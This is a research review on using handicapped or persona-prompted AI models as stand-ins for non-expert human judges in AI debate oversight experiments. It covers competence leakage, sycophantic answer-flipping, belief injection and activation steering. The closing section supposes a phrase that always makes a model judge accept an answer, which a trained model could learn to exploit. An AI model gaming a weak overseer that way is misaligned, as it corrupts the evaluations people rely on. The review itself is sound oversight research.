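The studies of tokens and time mostly let the models reason for as long as they needed. They therefore show which questions need more work, but provide little evidence about how cutting that work short affects a verdict. Hu and Wang came closer to testing this by running two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high "reasoning effort". On arithmetic, the number of tokens barely changed, and across six tasks the average match with human times was almost identical at all three settings. They concluded that the setting puts a ceiling on reasoning and that training largely determines how much a model uses below it. With only two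 related models, their statistical tests were inconclusive. Even so, an experimenter who selects "low effort" should check that the judge is thinking less.

A token ceiling also cuts the model off on the questions that need the most thought, while leaving easy ones unaffected. People can instead spend their time where it helps most. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied more than 12 million games and found that players thought for longer in positions where further thought was more useful, and that stronger players did this more. A tenant with five minutes to read a lease can likewise skip the clauses on rent and spend most of the time on those about pets.

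The amount of thought per token also varies. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging a small reasoning model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened its responses by about 1,000 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Extra time likewise helps people more on some tasks than on others. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people who answered a logic puzzle slowly did better than chance when the rule described a realistic situation, but not when it was arbitrary.

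A researcher could still calibrate a token limit for one model and one task. People would judge the material under several time limits, and the researcher would look for the token limit at which the model was as accurate as people were under each one. Because the scores would match by design, they would not be evidence that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a hurried person.

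## Asking the model to act as a non-expert

A persona prompt is the easiest handicap to apply. The experimenter keeps a capable model, shows it all the evidence, does not limit its reasoning, and adds a sentence to its instructions. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this one: "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject." For the lease dispute, the experimenter might add that the judge rents a flat and has never studied law.

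The added sentence doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model knows as much as it did before. It can still work out that a schedule overrides a clause, but it has to guess what a tenant would conclude and answer with that. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its imitation of a novice starts from an expert's view of the problem. They call this the competence paradox. Their argument is theoretical, but most of the experiments below support it.

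Removing knowledge from a model takes further training. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give plausible wrong answers on selected Python topics. The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 75% after the lightest version of this training and below 50% after the heaviest. Retraining then restored only part of the lost accuracy. This method changes what the model can do, but the wrong answers came from a list of plausible alternatives, so they may not be the ones beginners give.

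### What personas do to test scores

Basil and colleagues tried expert and non-expert personas on six models from OpenAI and Google, all now well behind the best. The non-experts were a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The questions were 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 300 ten-option questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro.

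Expert personas rarely helped. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, where calling the model an engineering expert added 8.9 percentage points. Non-expert personas often lowered scores, and the more ignorance a persona implied, the more it tended to hurt, but the effect depended on the model:

- On the science questions, all three non-expert personas lowered the score of o4-mini.
- For GPT-4o on the same questions, the toddler persona caused a statistically significant drop.
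- The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by 9.8 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 16.
- On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson personas both lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The layperson is the persona closest to a non-expert human overseer. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary of the study, singles it out as a persona whose effect varied by model, so an experimenter cannot assume that it will weaken a given judge at all. The study may also understate the effect personas can have, because every run began with a general instruction describing the model as "a very intelligent assistant", which contradicts the non-expert roles.

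*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports how much accuracy changed with a similar prompt, which asked models to answer as a student with limited mastery of the subject. Across 84 combinations of 21 models or model settings and four exams, accuracy fell in 47, rose in 35 and stayed the same in two. On average, it fell by 0.2 points. The largest drop was 5.5 points, for Llama 2 13B on medical questions, and the largest gain was 3 points. The prompt deliberately left the model to decide what a weak student is like, so a fuller description might have had more effect.

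### Whether the lost points fall where laypeople fail

Basil and colleagues found that a persona could dramatically change the results on individual questions, in both directions, even when the overall score barely moved. Losing expert knowledge should lower scores on questions that need it without raising scores on others, so these swings look more like the noise from the random-flip control. The study did not compare the models' errors with laypeople's answers to the same questions.

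These questions are also poorly suited to finding a pattern in human answers for a model to match, because non-experts are mostly guessing. On GPQA, skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

School and professional exams are better for this purpose because they come with records of how many students found each question hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, which used 667 medical licensing questions, more than 90% of models correctly answered each of about 156 questions, or 70% of the hardest third. To resemble a weak student, a model would have to miss many of these. The persona typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, or fewer than seven questions, so it could not have produced enough errors even if all of them fell on these hard questions. On the mathematics section of the SAT, an American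 college admissions test, the share of hard questions that nearly all models solved was lower, at 32%.

### Competence leakage

Most research on whether models can imitate people who know less than the models do concerns simulated students, which developers use to train teachers and test tutoring software. This research is useful here because researchers can compare the simulated students' answers with those of real students. But it applies to judges only by analogy, because a student has to produce an answer, while a judge chooses between answers that others defend. Judging may require different knowledge and lead to different mistakes.

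Competence leakage is a model's use of knowledge or skill that its assigned persona should lack. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms. In the first, the model solves the problem despite its role. A judge playing the tenant might explain in everyday language that the schedule obviously takes priority. This makes the judge too accurate. In the second, the model knows it should make a mistake but puts it where no real learner would. The same judge might decide that "all flats" leaves out flat 9, which hardly any tenant would believe. Such mistakes can bring the judge's score down to a human level while making its errors less human.

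Conversation seems to make leakage worse. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a profile listing its knowledge and misconceptions. In the subtraction and science lessons, most departures from the profile were cases where the pupil knew too much. Less often, the pupil recognised its own misconception or learned from the conversation when it should not have.

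Xu and colleagues then replayed moments at which a pupil had leaked. With GPT-5.3-chat as the subtraction pupil, the leak recurred 62% of the time when the model saw only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also had some version of the preceding conversation. In the science lesson, the rates were 22% with the question alone and 33% to 47% with the conversation. These figures don't show how often leakage happens in general, because the researchers chose conversations that contained violations. But they suggest that testing a persona on single questions may overstate how well a model maintains it through several rounds of debate. More capable models generally leaked less, although GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversation when it reasoned at high effort than when it did not reason.

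A simulated learner should also change its mind for the right reasons. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a wrong answer to defend as a student, followed by one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. They scored how selectively the model switched to the correct answer:

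selective flip score = targeted rate − (misaligned rate + generic rate) / 2

On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer after 91% of targeted comments, 89% of misaligned ones and 73% of generic ones. Its score was therefore 0.10, which is 0.91 minus the average of the other two rates, 0.81. A student who changed only when the feedback addressed the misconception would score 1. Apparently, any correction prompted the model to solve the problem properly. However, the prompt supplied the wrong answer without the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer which feedback was relevant. Instructing it to consider that relevance raised the score only to 0.14. Further training raised some models' scores by as much as 0.56, but it used responses that another model had written to fit the theory rather than responses from real students.

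A judge that behaved this way would drop its assigned error as soon as anyone objected, making debate look more helpful than it is. But when Carro and colleagues wrote a belief into Claude Sonnet 4's prompt, debate left its accuracy almost unchanged. A teacher's correction carries more authority than an argument from one of two opposing debaters, which may explain some of the difference, but neither response was like a person's.

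### A prompt that lowers the score too far

Detailed instructions combined with examples can suppress a model's skill. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) listed which mathematical skills a simulated pupil had and lacked, told the model to make consistent mistakes on the missing ones, and added examples of right and wrong answers. Neither the instructions nor the examples worked well alone. With both, Claude's accuracy on the missing fourth-grade skills fell to 7.6% of its normal level, while it kept nearly all of its accuracy on the other skills.

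Claude's accuracy on fractions fell to zero. The questions had four options, so a pupil who knew nothing about fractions and guessed would get about a quarter of them right, and would miss all 20 only about once in 300 attempts. A model that always avoids the right answer must be identifying it first. Here the leaked knowledge lowers the score instead of raising it, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has stopped using its knowledge of the subject. A judge given the same instruction might reliably side with the liar, and better honest arguments would only help it identify the answer to avoid.

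### Predicting the learner from the outside

HACHIMI-II changes the task. Jiang and colleagues ask the model to predict what a particular student will do next, instead of asking it to be that student. Expert knowledge then becomes an advantage, because predicting where someone will leave the correct path requires knowing the path. The method has four steps, and it needs no additional training:

1. The model summarises the student's record, in the third person. In the tests on exam questions, the record held 20 or 30 earlier answers. The summary also draws on the best-matching profile from a collection of a million generated student personas, which suggests traits such as motivation.
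2. For the current question, the model infers which of the necessary knowledge the student has, what error is likely, and how confident the student will be.
3. Fixed rules turn these inferences into limits on the answer, such as a maximum length or a required error at a certain step.
4. The model writes the answer within those limits, checks it and tries again if it has broken one.

In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The whole trip covers 600 metres in 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12 metres a minute. HACHIMI-II predicted that one third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, while all three role-playing methods gave 12. The real child got the question wrong, but the data show only whether each answer was right, so we can't confirm that the child answered 12.5.

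Jiang and colleagues used the same large model, Qwen3.5-397B, for every method. In the table, "role-play" is a plain request to answer as a student. The weighted coin, an additional control, gets each question right at random with a probability equal to the student's true score. It is calculated from the average scores of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of students.

| | Third-grade maths, China | Multiple-choice maths, Eedi | School-leaving science exam, Brazil |
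|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average score | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| Role-play's average score | 50% | 59% | 83% |
| HACHIMI-II's average score | 83% | 59% | 38% |
| Same result as the student: role-play | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Same result as the student: HACHIMI-II | 75% | 61% | 63% |
| Same result as the student: weighted coin | about 74% | about 59% | about 57% |
| Match on question difficulty: role-play | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
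| Match on question difficulty: HACHIMI-II | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Role-play erred in both directions, scoring far too low on one test and far too high on another. It also gave weak and strong students almost the same score. On the Brazilian exam, the weakest third of students got 22% of the questions right, while role-play gave them 83% and HACHIMI-II gave them 15%. Adding the student's record to the role-play prompt helped little, and agreement was at most 53% on any test. Most of the difference between HACHIMI-II and role-play came from the inference in the second step. Without it, HACHIMI-II's average on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%.

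HACHIMI-II is much better at reproducing how well each student does than at predicting which questions that student will miss. On the Chinese test, it matched students' results only about as often as a coin weighted by each student's true score, and a model that answered everything correctly would have matched them 83% of the time. Role-play was slightly better there at ranking the questions by difficulty. The best evidence that HACHIMI-II captures something about the errors themselves comes from the Brazilian exam, where it beat the coin by about six points. The coin is a demanding control because HACHIMI-II didn't have the true scores and had to estimate ability from 20 or 30 answers.

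Jiang and colleagues also tested how well HACHIMI-II and role-playing methods predicted students' next messages in real tutoring conversations. When a student had expanded 3(*n* − 4) as 3*n* − 4, HACHIMI-II made the same mistake, while the role-playing methods all gave the correct 3*n* − 12. Across two sets of conversations, the role-playing methods made no error in 82% to 93% of the messages where the real student had made one. An error counted as reproduced if it involved the same type of knowledge, step and cause. HACHIMI-II reproduced 32% of the real errors in one set and 57% in the other, compared with 17% and 11% for the best alternative. In the second set, however, about two-thirds of HACHIMI-II's errors were in messages where the real student had made none, so it missed fewer real errors partly by making more misplaced ones.

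### Training on recorded answers

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples, fits the model to human answers more directly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Llama models on 1,147 mathematics conversations between tutors and pupils. They compared these models with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which are much stronger but were only prompted.

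The fine-tuned models were more like the pupils on most measures, including wording and the kind of move a pupil made, such as answering or asking for help. Prompted models were better at matching whether the pupil was right, but mainly because both they and the pupils were usually right. When a pupil made an error, the fine-tuned models repeated it 5% to 8% of the time and the prompted models 1% to 3%. Scarlatos and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the conversation it was imitating, including the pupil's errors, but it repeated only 19% of them. A prompted model may therefore fail to reproduce human errors even when the prompt describes them.

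The 5% to 8% and HACHIMI-II's 32% come from the same collection of tutoring conversations, but they are not directly comparable because Scarlatos and colleagues required the same error, while Jiang and colleagues required only the same categories of error. Plain role-play scored 2% on the stricter test and 16% on the looser one, though the two tests used different models.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model to each of 60 people. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the pooled records of many learners in a subject, then trained it further on one person's records. They compared these models with GPT-5.4, which received each person's profile in its prompt.

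| | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: chose the player's actual move | 23% | 52% |
| English essays: match to the learner's errors (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Maths: chose the student's actual option | 61% | 64% |
| Chess: reached the correct move after guidance | 72% | 91% |
| Maths: reached the correct answer after guidance | 71% | 92% |

Training more than doubled the match in chess but helped only slightly in the other two subjects. Chess also had the most training data, with about 1,000 records per player, compared with 153 per mathematics student and 73 per English learner. Because the subjects differ in many other ways, these results don't prove that the amount of data explains the gap.

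In the last two rows, chess and mathematics, a model wrote the guidance afterwards, so the real learners never saw it. Simulators scored highly there for reaching the correct answer, regardless of what the learner would have done. That measure suits Yang and colleagues' purpose, since they wanted a teachable student for training AI tutors. It would be misleading for a stand-in judge, because a judge that always reached the right answer would get a perfect score and hide every case in which people stay unconvinced.

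### What this means for a simulated judge

By analogy, an experimenter could show a model judge a tenant's earlier verdicts and ask which side that tenant will believe in the next debate, instead of telling the model that it is a tenant. The model could then use its knowledge of leases to recognise that the argument about furnished flats is false and that this tenant is likely to fall for it. These studies did not test this with debates, so whether it would work is unknown.

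Modelling an individual judge from their earlier verdicts would need records that debate experiments seldom produce. HACHIMI-II used 20 or 30 earlier answers per student, whereas Carro and colleagues have only one verdict per person in their main debate condition. Michael and colleagues come closer, with an average of about 22 per participant. Fine-tuning one model on everyone's verdicts, which is close to what Irving and colleagues originally proposed, would not require a long history from each person. It would still need many verdicts, and the model would represent a typical judge rather than the variety among judges. Unlike ordinary training labels, human verdicts can be recorded without anyone knowing the right answer.

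The greater risk is that a fitted judge fails on tasks unlike those in the records it was fitted to. Scarlatos and colleagues tested one collection of mathematics conversations, and Yang and colleagues trained a new base model for each subject. Neither result shows that a model fitted to people's errors in one field can predict their errors in another. A judge trained on lease disputes may learn that tenants overlook schedules, but this would help little in predicting what the same people overlook in a computer program. A persona prompt can be used with any task, though the errors it produces on a new task may be no more humanlike than those it produced on earlier ones.

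Researchers could test whether a model judge can stand in for non-experts by recording people's verdicts in several subjects, fitting the judge to the verdicts in all but one, and predicting the verdicts in the subject left out. The fitted judge should predict these verdicts better than a judge given only a persona prompt, and better than a baseline that randomly marks each person right or wrong based on their earlier accuracy. It should also predict which false arguments people accept.

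## Giving the judge a person's background and beliefs

In the last of the five handicaps, the experimenter writes a particular person's age, education, politics and opinions into the judge's instructions and asks for a verdict from that person's point of view. Telling a model to act as a layperson specifies only what it doesn't know. It doesn't give the model a layperson's opinions, such as a tenant's conviction that landlords may never forbid pets. If adding a profile works, the model should make the errors that come from a prior belief, and the verdicts from a hundred different profiles should vary roughly as those of a hundred people do.

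### Profiles copied from real participants

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and recruited 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks do not work. They judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks," answering true or false before and after a debate or a consultancy. GPT-4o argued in both formats. The judge could ask questions, and the AIs could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation.

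GPT-4o also served as the model judge. Its instructions began with one participant's age, gender, politics, income, ethnicity, first language, education, religion and the kind of place they grew up in. The instructions then listed the participant's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether masks give real protection and whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment. The researchers had given each participant claims close in meaning to the survey questions. The profile therefore often included the opinion most relevant to the claim, which should have made imitation fairly easy.

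| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, debaters unaware of it | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, debaters aware of it | 78.5% |

The debaters who argued before human judges knew nothing about them, so 77.3% is the fairer comparison. Debaters who know the judge may argue differently. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described the judge to debaters and let them choose a side on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The debaters tended to choose the side the judge would favour. On the COVID-19 claims, the experimenters assigned the sides, and telling the debaters about the judge's persona made a difference of only 1.2 points.

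The researchers present the high scores as a reason to use models with personas as overseers. But high scores are a drawback in a stand-in for people, since the plain model already matched people's accuracy and the personas pushed it seven or eight points higher. It also isn't clear that the personas caused the gain. The persona instructions also told the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source link, and to challenge claims that lacked one. The plain instructions had no such rule, and stricter standards of evidence could raise accuracy by themselves.

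### Agreement with the person in the profile

Accuracy aside, a good imitation should give the same verdicts as the person it imitates. The plain model agreed with the human judge in 67.9% of debates, and the model with a persona in 66.1%. The study labels the second figure only as "personalized", which could mean either persona condition, but the choice hardly affects the result. For the plain model, chance-corrected agreement works out as follows:

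expected agreement = 0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 0.580

chance-corrected agreement = (0.679 − 0.580) / (1 − 0.580) = 0.24

| GPT-4o as judge | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 67.9% | 58.0% | 0.24 |
| Persona, if debaters were unaware of it | 66.1% | 61.0% | 0.13 |
| Persona, if debaters were aware of it | 66.1% | 61.5% | 0.12 |

A more accurate judge agrees with people more often by chance, so the personas' 66.1% overstates how closely they match people. The difference in accuracy would still allow chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8, so that limit doesn't explain the low figure. With 448 debates, each value could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, and the drop from 0.24 may be due to chance. But these results don't suggest that giving the model 13 of a person's opinions and a sketch of their life brought its verdicts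 any closer to that person's. Among sceptical participants, raw agreement was 70.4% with the plain model and 64.8% with the model that had their opinions in its prompt.

In consultancy, by contrast, agreement rose from 52.2% without a persona to 64.7% with one. Assuming the model's accuracy was between 50% and 80%, chance-corrected agreement rose from about zero (−0.09 to 0.04) to between 0.20 and 0.29. This may be because a judge who hears only one side has little except prior beliefs to set against it. The human scores fit this explanation, since sceptics were right 64.3% of the time after consultancy and people with mainstream views 55.9%, while after debate the two groups were only two points apart. A persona may therefore help most where people's beliefs make the most difference, though the evidence comes from one model and one topic.

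None of this would have affected the choice between the two procedures, because debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge in the study, by 10 points for people and by 19 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### A belief that moves accuracy by 78 points

The claims about COVID-19 were only loosely connected to people's general views, so a sceptic could still judge many of them correctly. Carro and colleagues wrote claims with a much closer connection. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each, they wrote a true general statement, a false one, and ten pairs of specific claims. The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. In one pair, the first claim is that the American government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and the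 second is that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Anyone who accepts the false general statement has an obvious reason to choose the second claim, since there would have been nothing to ban.

Human participants first said which general statement they believed, which split them into two groups of similar size. They then chose between the specific claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, with at most 100 words per turn.

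Models already get most of these facts right, so the researchers could not sort them in the same way. Instead, they ran each model judge once with the true general statement in its instructions and once with the false one. They told the judge that the statement was its prior belief and that it should "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions".

With this set-up, Claude Sonnet 4's starting accuracy was 52.3%, the average of 91.4% with the true belief in its prompt and 13.1% with the false one. Without any added belief it scored 85%, so the true belief added about 6 points and the false one removed 72. Any model that followed both prompts would start near 50% regardless of its knowledge, so the 52.3% doesn't show that the judge was ignorant of the subject.

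The same split is much narrower among people. The table shows accuracy before and after debate. Its second row adds two more groups of people, who gave their verdicts before discussing the debate with other judges.

| Judge | True general belief | False general belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group (92) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| People, all three debate groups (324) | 64.6% → 70.2% | 28.0% → 44.1% | 48.5% → 58.6% |
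| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

In the larger human sample, the gain from debate is about 10 points instead of 16. The main group happened to start low, so part of its rise was probably regression to the mean. There is little doubt that debate helped, because across the three groups 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one.

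Debate narrowed the gap between people with true and false beliefs from 42 points to 26 in the main group, but widened it from 78 points to 85 for Claude. In the main group, 36 people with a false general belief began with the wrong specific answer, and 13 of them (36%) corrected it, while Claude corrected 13 of 172 such answers (8%). Claude also began with 26 right answers despite the false belief, but abandoned 23 of them after the debates. Taken separately, the gains in the two human groups are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but no plausible error would explain the difference between people and Claude.

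GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points from debate, close to the gain in the larger human sample, so either would seem a suitable stand-in if judged only on the average. But Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 97% with one belief and under 4% with the other, and no group of people in the study was that consistent. People's specific answers fitted their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models given a belief in the prompt. For example, a person can doubt that supersonic airliners ever worked and still half remember that the United States banned them.

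Debate moved people with false beliefs towards the truth, but Claude stayed where it was or got worse. Under consultancy, people's gap hardly changed, from 23 points to 24, and there was no consistent effect on their accuracy. Claude's gap, however, shrank from 81 points to 54 because the model gave way to the consultant whichever belief it had.

### Confidence and groups of judges

Carro and colleagues' participants had an average confidence of 58 out of 100 in their initial answers, compared with 85 for Claude. Reading a debate made people more confident but made Claude slightly less confident, even when its accuracy improved.

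Claude's confidence also depended more on the belief it was assigned than on whether its answer was right. In the group experiments, judges with a true belief were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time. For judges with a false belief, this was the case only 10% to 37% of the time. Keeping only the confident verdicts would make human judgments more reliable, but with these model judges it would keep more of the errors.

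Combining several judges helped people much more than it helped Claude. Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. With three copies of Claude, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is within the range of chance, and seven copies did no better. When two of the three copies had the false belief, the majority was right 12% of the time before and after debate, while accuracy in the corresponding human groups rose from 19% to 42%.

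Discussing the debate in small groups afterward did not improve people's accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The whole drop came from groups in which two of the three had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in groups of seven that mixed five models with varied demographic personas. Because both the models and the personas varied, this is not evidence that personas alone supply useful diversity.

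One experiment put a person in a chat room with two model judges, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. All three had read the same debate. At every stage, the gap in accuracy between those with true and false beliefs was 62 to 66 points for models and 27 to 32 points for people.

### Inducing a belief inside the model

An instruction can be ignored or taken too literally, so Carro and colleagues also tried to change the judge more directly. They used three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, because this method needs access to a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. The method, persona capping, has three steps:

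1. The model answers 50 science questions in the role of a persona who would probably hold the true beliefs, such as an astronomer, or the false ones, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying. It does this with three different descriptions of each persona.
2. The researchers average the activations over these answers and subtract the average for the model's ordinary answers. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that represents the persona.
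3. While the model judges, a program checks in eight neighbouring layers how far the activations *h* point along *v*. If the value is below a threshold τ, the program raises it to τ.

In symbols, where *h* · *v* measures how far *h* points along *v*:

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If *h* · *v* is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3*v*, which raises *h* · *v* to 5. If *h* · *v* is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ so that the persona's own answers exceeded it three-quarters of the time.

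| Method | Specific answers that matched the intended belief |
|---|---|
| Persona capping alone | 58.0% |
| Belief in the prompt | 76.3% |
| Belief and persona capping | 75.6% |
| Belief and demographic persona | 77.9% |
| All three | 79.0% |

Capping alone was a poor way to instil a falsehood. Llama and Qwen gave the intended wrong answer only 34% and 37% of the time, little more than the 26% and 32% they got wrong with no intervention. Gemma gave it 77% of the time, but capping towards the well-informed personas also lowered its accuracy, from 72% to about 62%, which looks more like general damage than a change of belief. The choice of personas may be partly to blame, because knowing that someone is an artist or a peace activist tells you very little about their views on quantum computers.

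The demographic personas combined a randomly chosen disability status, religion, race, gender and political affiliation. On these topics, adding a persona to the stated belief made no detectable difference to how well the judge adopted the belief. A background might matter more on a subject where it predicts people's opinions, as political affiliation often does.

Debate did not significantly improve any of the small models under any method. Their verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first. With no added belief, Llama was right in 83% of debates that opened with the correct side and 42% of those that opened with the wrong one. The figures for Gemma were 68% and 27%, while Claude showed no such order effect.

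### Why debate corrected people and not Claude

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The commercial models knew most of the answers, scoring 85% to 93% with no added belief, so they had little to learn. In experiments that hid the source text, a model judge gained as much from debate as people did. This explains the small gains of the models with no added belief well, but it is less useful for explaining the results with a false belief in the prompt. All five commercial models had the relevant knowledge, yet with a false belief two improved clearly, one barely changed and two got worse.

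The instructions are a more likely cause of those differences. Carro and colleagues told the judge to keep to its assigned perspective throughout. After the debate, they told it to decide only from that belief and the arguments, to disregard its general knowledge, and to revise the belief if the arguments were strong enough. A model that gives more weight to the first instruction will defend the false belief, while one that gives more weight to the last will correct it. Either way, the verdict reflects how the model resolves conflicting instructions more than whether the debate persuaded it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not vary the wording. An experimenter could easily do so by stating the belief for the first answer and dropping the instruction to stay in character before the second.

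The prompt also repeated the judge's earlier answer after a debate and told the model to take it into account, whereas after a consultancy it referred only to the assigned belief. This reminder may have made Claude less likely to change its answer in debate. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the group discussions, Claude judges with a false belief also lost accuracy after reading the debate, even though their prompt did not repeat the earlier answer.

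Another possibility is that the judges were too close in ability to the debaters. Carro and colleagues tentatively propose that debate works best at an intermediate distance, with Claude Sonnet 4 too near to Opus 4.5 and the small open models too far away. The results do not fully fit this proposal. GPT-5.2 is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, but it was the only model to gain significantly without an added belief. People knew less about the topics than the small models, scoring about 48% before debate against 68% to 74%, yet their scores rose after debate while the small models' scores fell. Distance in knowledge is evidently the wrong measure. People may be far from the debaters in what they know but much nearer in their ability to follow an argument.

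Kenton, Siegel and colleagues proposed that models judge debates badly because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. The small models favored whichever side spoke first, as one would expect from a judge that cannot weigh two speeches. Claude did not, so unfamiliarity with debates is a weaker explanation for its results.

I think the conflicting instructions are the explanation to test first for the models with an added belief, because it is the only one of the four that predicts such different responses from models with similar knowledge.

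### What a faithful judge would have to reproduce

Both sets of prompts stated beliefs about the subject of the debate, but people who supervise an AI also have beliefs about the AI. *Confirmation bias* studied what happens when supervisors know that the AI is usually right but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, which in this case was that the AI was probably right.

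In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, talked to an early OpenAI chat model, and answered again. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for exactly three of the four. People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's answer.

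People answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 38% of the time when it was wrong. They did show some discernment, since talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 cases where someone overcame a wrong answer, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the truth together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer.

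Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them defer less to the AI, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the other half's 69%. A stand-in for these people should therefore defer less after seeing both sides and improve mainly on questions the AI gets wrong, an effect that testing only overall accuracy would miss.

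The COVID-19 consultancies contain a similar mixture of deference and judgment:

| Human judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 50.7% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 18.9% |
| Right | The same right answer | 10.4% |

People deferred to a lone adviser very often, but more often when the adviser was right. Their initial confidence also mattered. After consultancy, 41% of the right answers they had held with low confidence became wrong, compared with 27% of those held with high confidence. A profile made of yes-or-no answers leaves out this confidence, so the model gets the same input for a firm conviction as for a vague impression. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also asked participants how much experience they had with AI tools, which might help to predict deference,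 but the profiles left this out.

People kept relying on the AI's answer even when they had time to research it. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. By contrast, Claude's confidence fell after every consultancy and debate that Carro and colleagues ran with a belief in its prompt, so a developer who tested oversight on that judge would not see the danger of research making people more confident in wrong answers.

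## Whether lessons learned against a weakened judge carry over to people

Suppose a weakened model and a group of tenants judge 1,000 wrong answers about leases and accept nearly the same ones. By the measures used so far, the model is a good stand-in. But one of the answers contains a phrase that always gets the model to accept an answer and never fools a tenant. Nobody would notice this one disagreement, yet it can determine what another model learns if a developer trains that model to produce answers the judge accepts.

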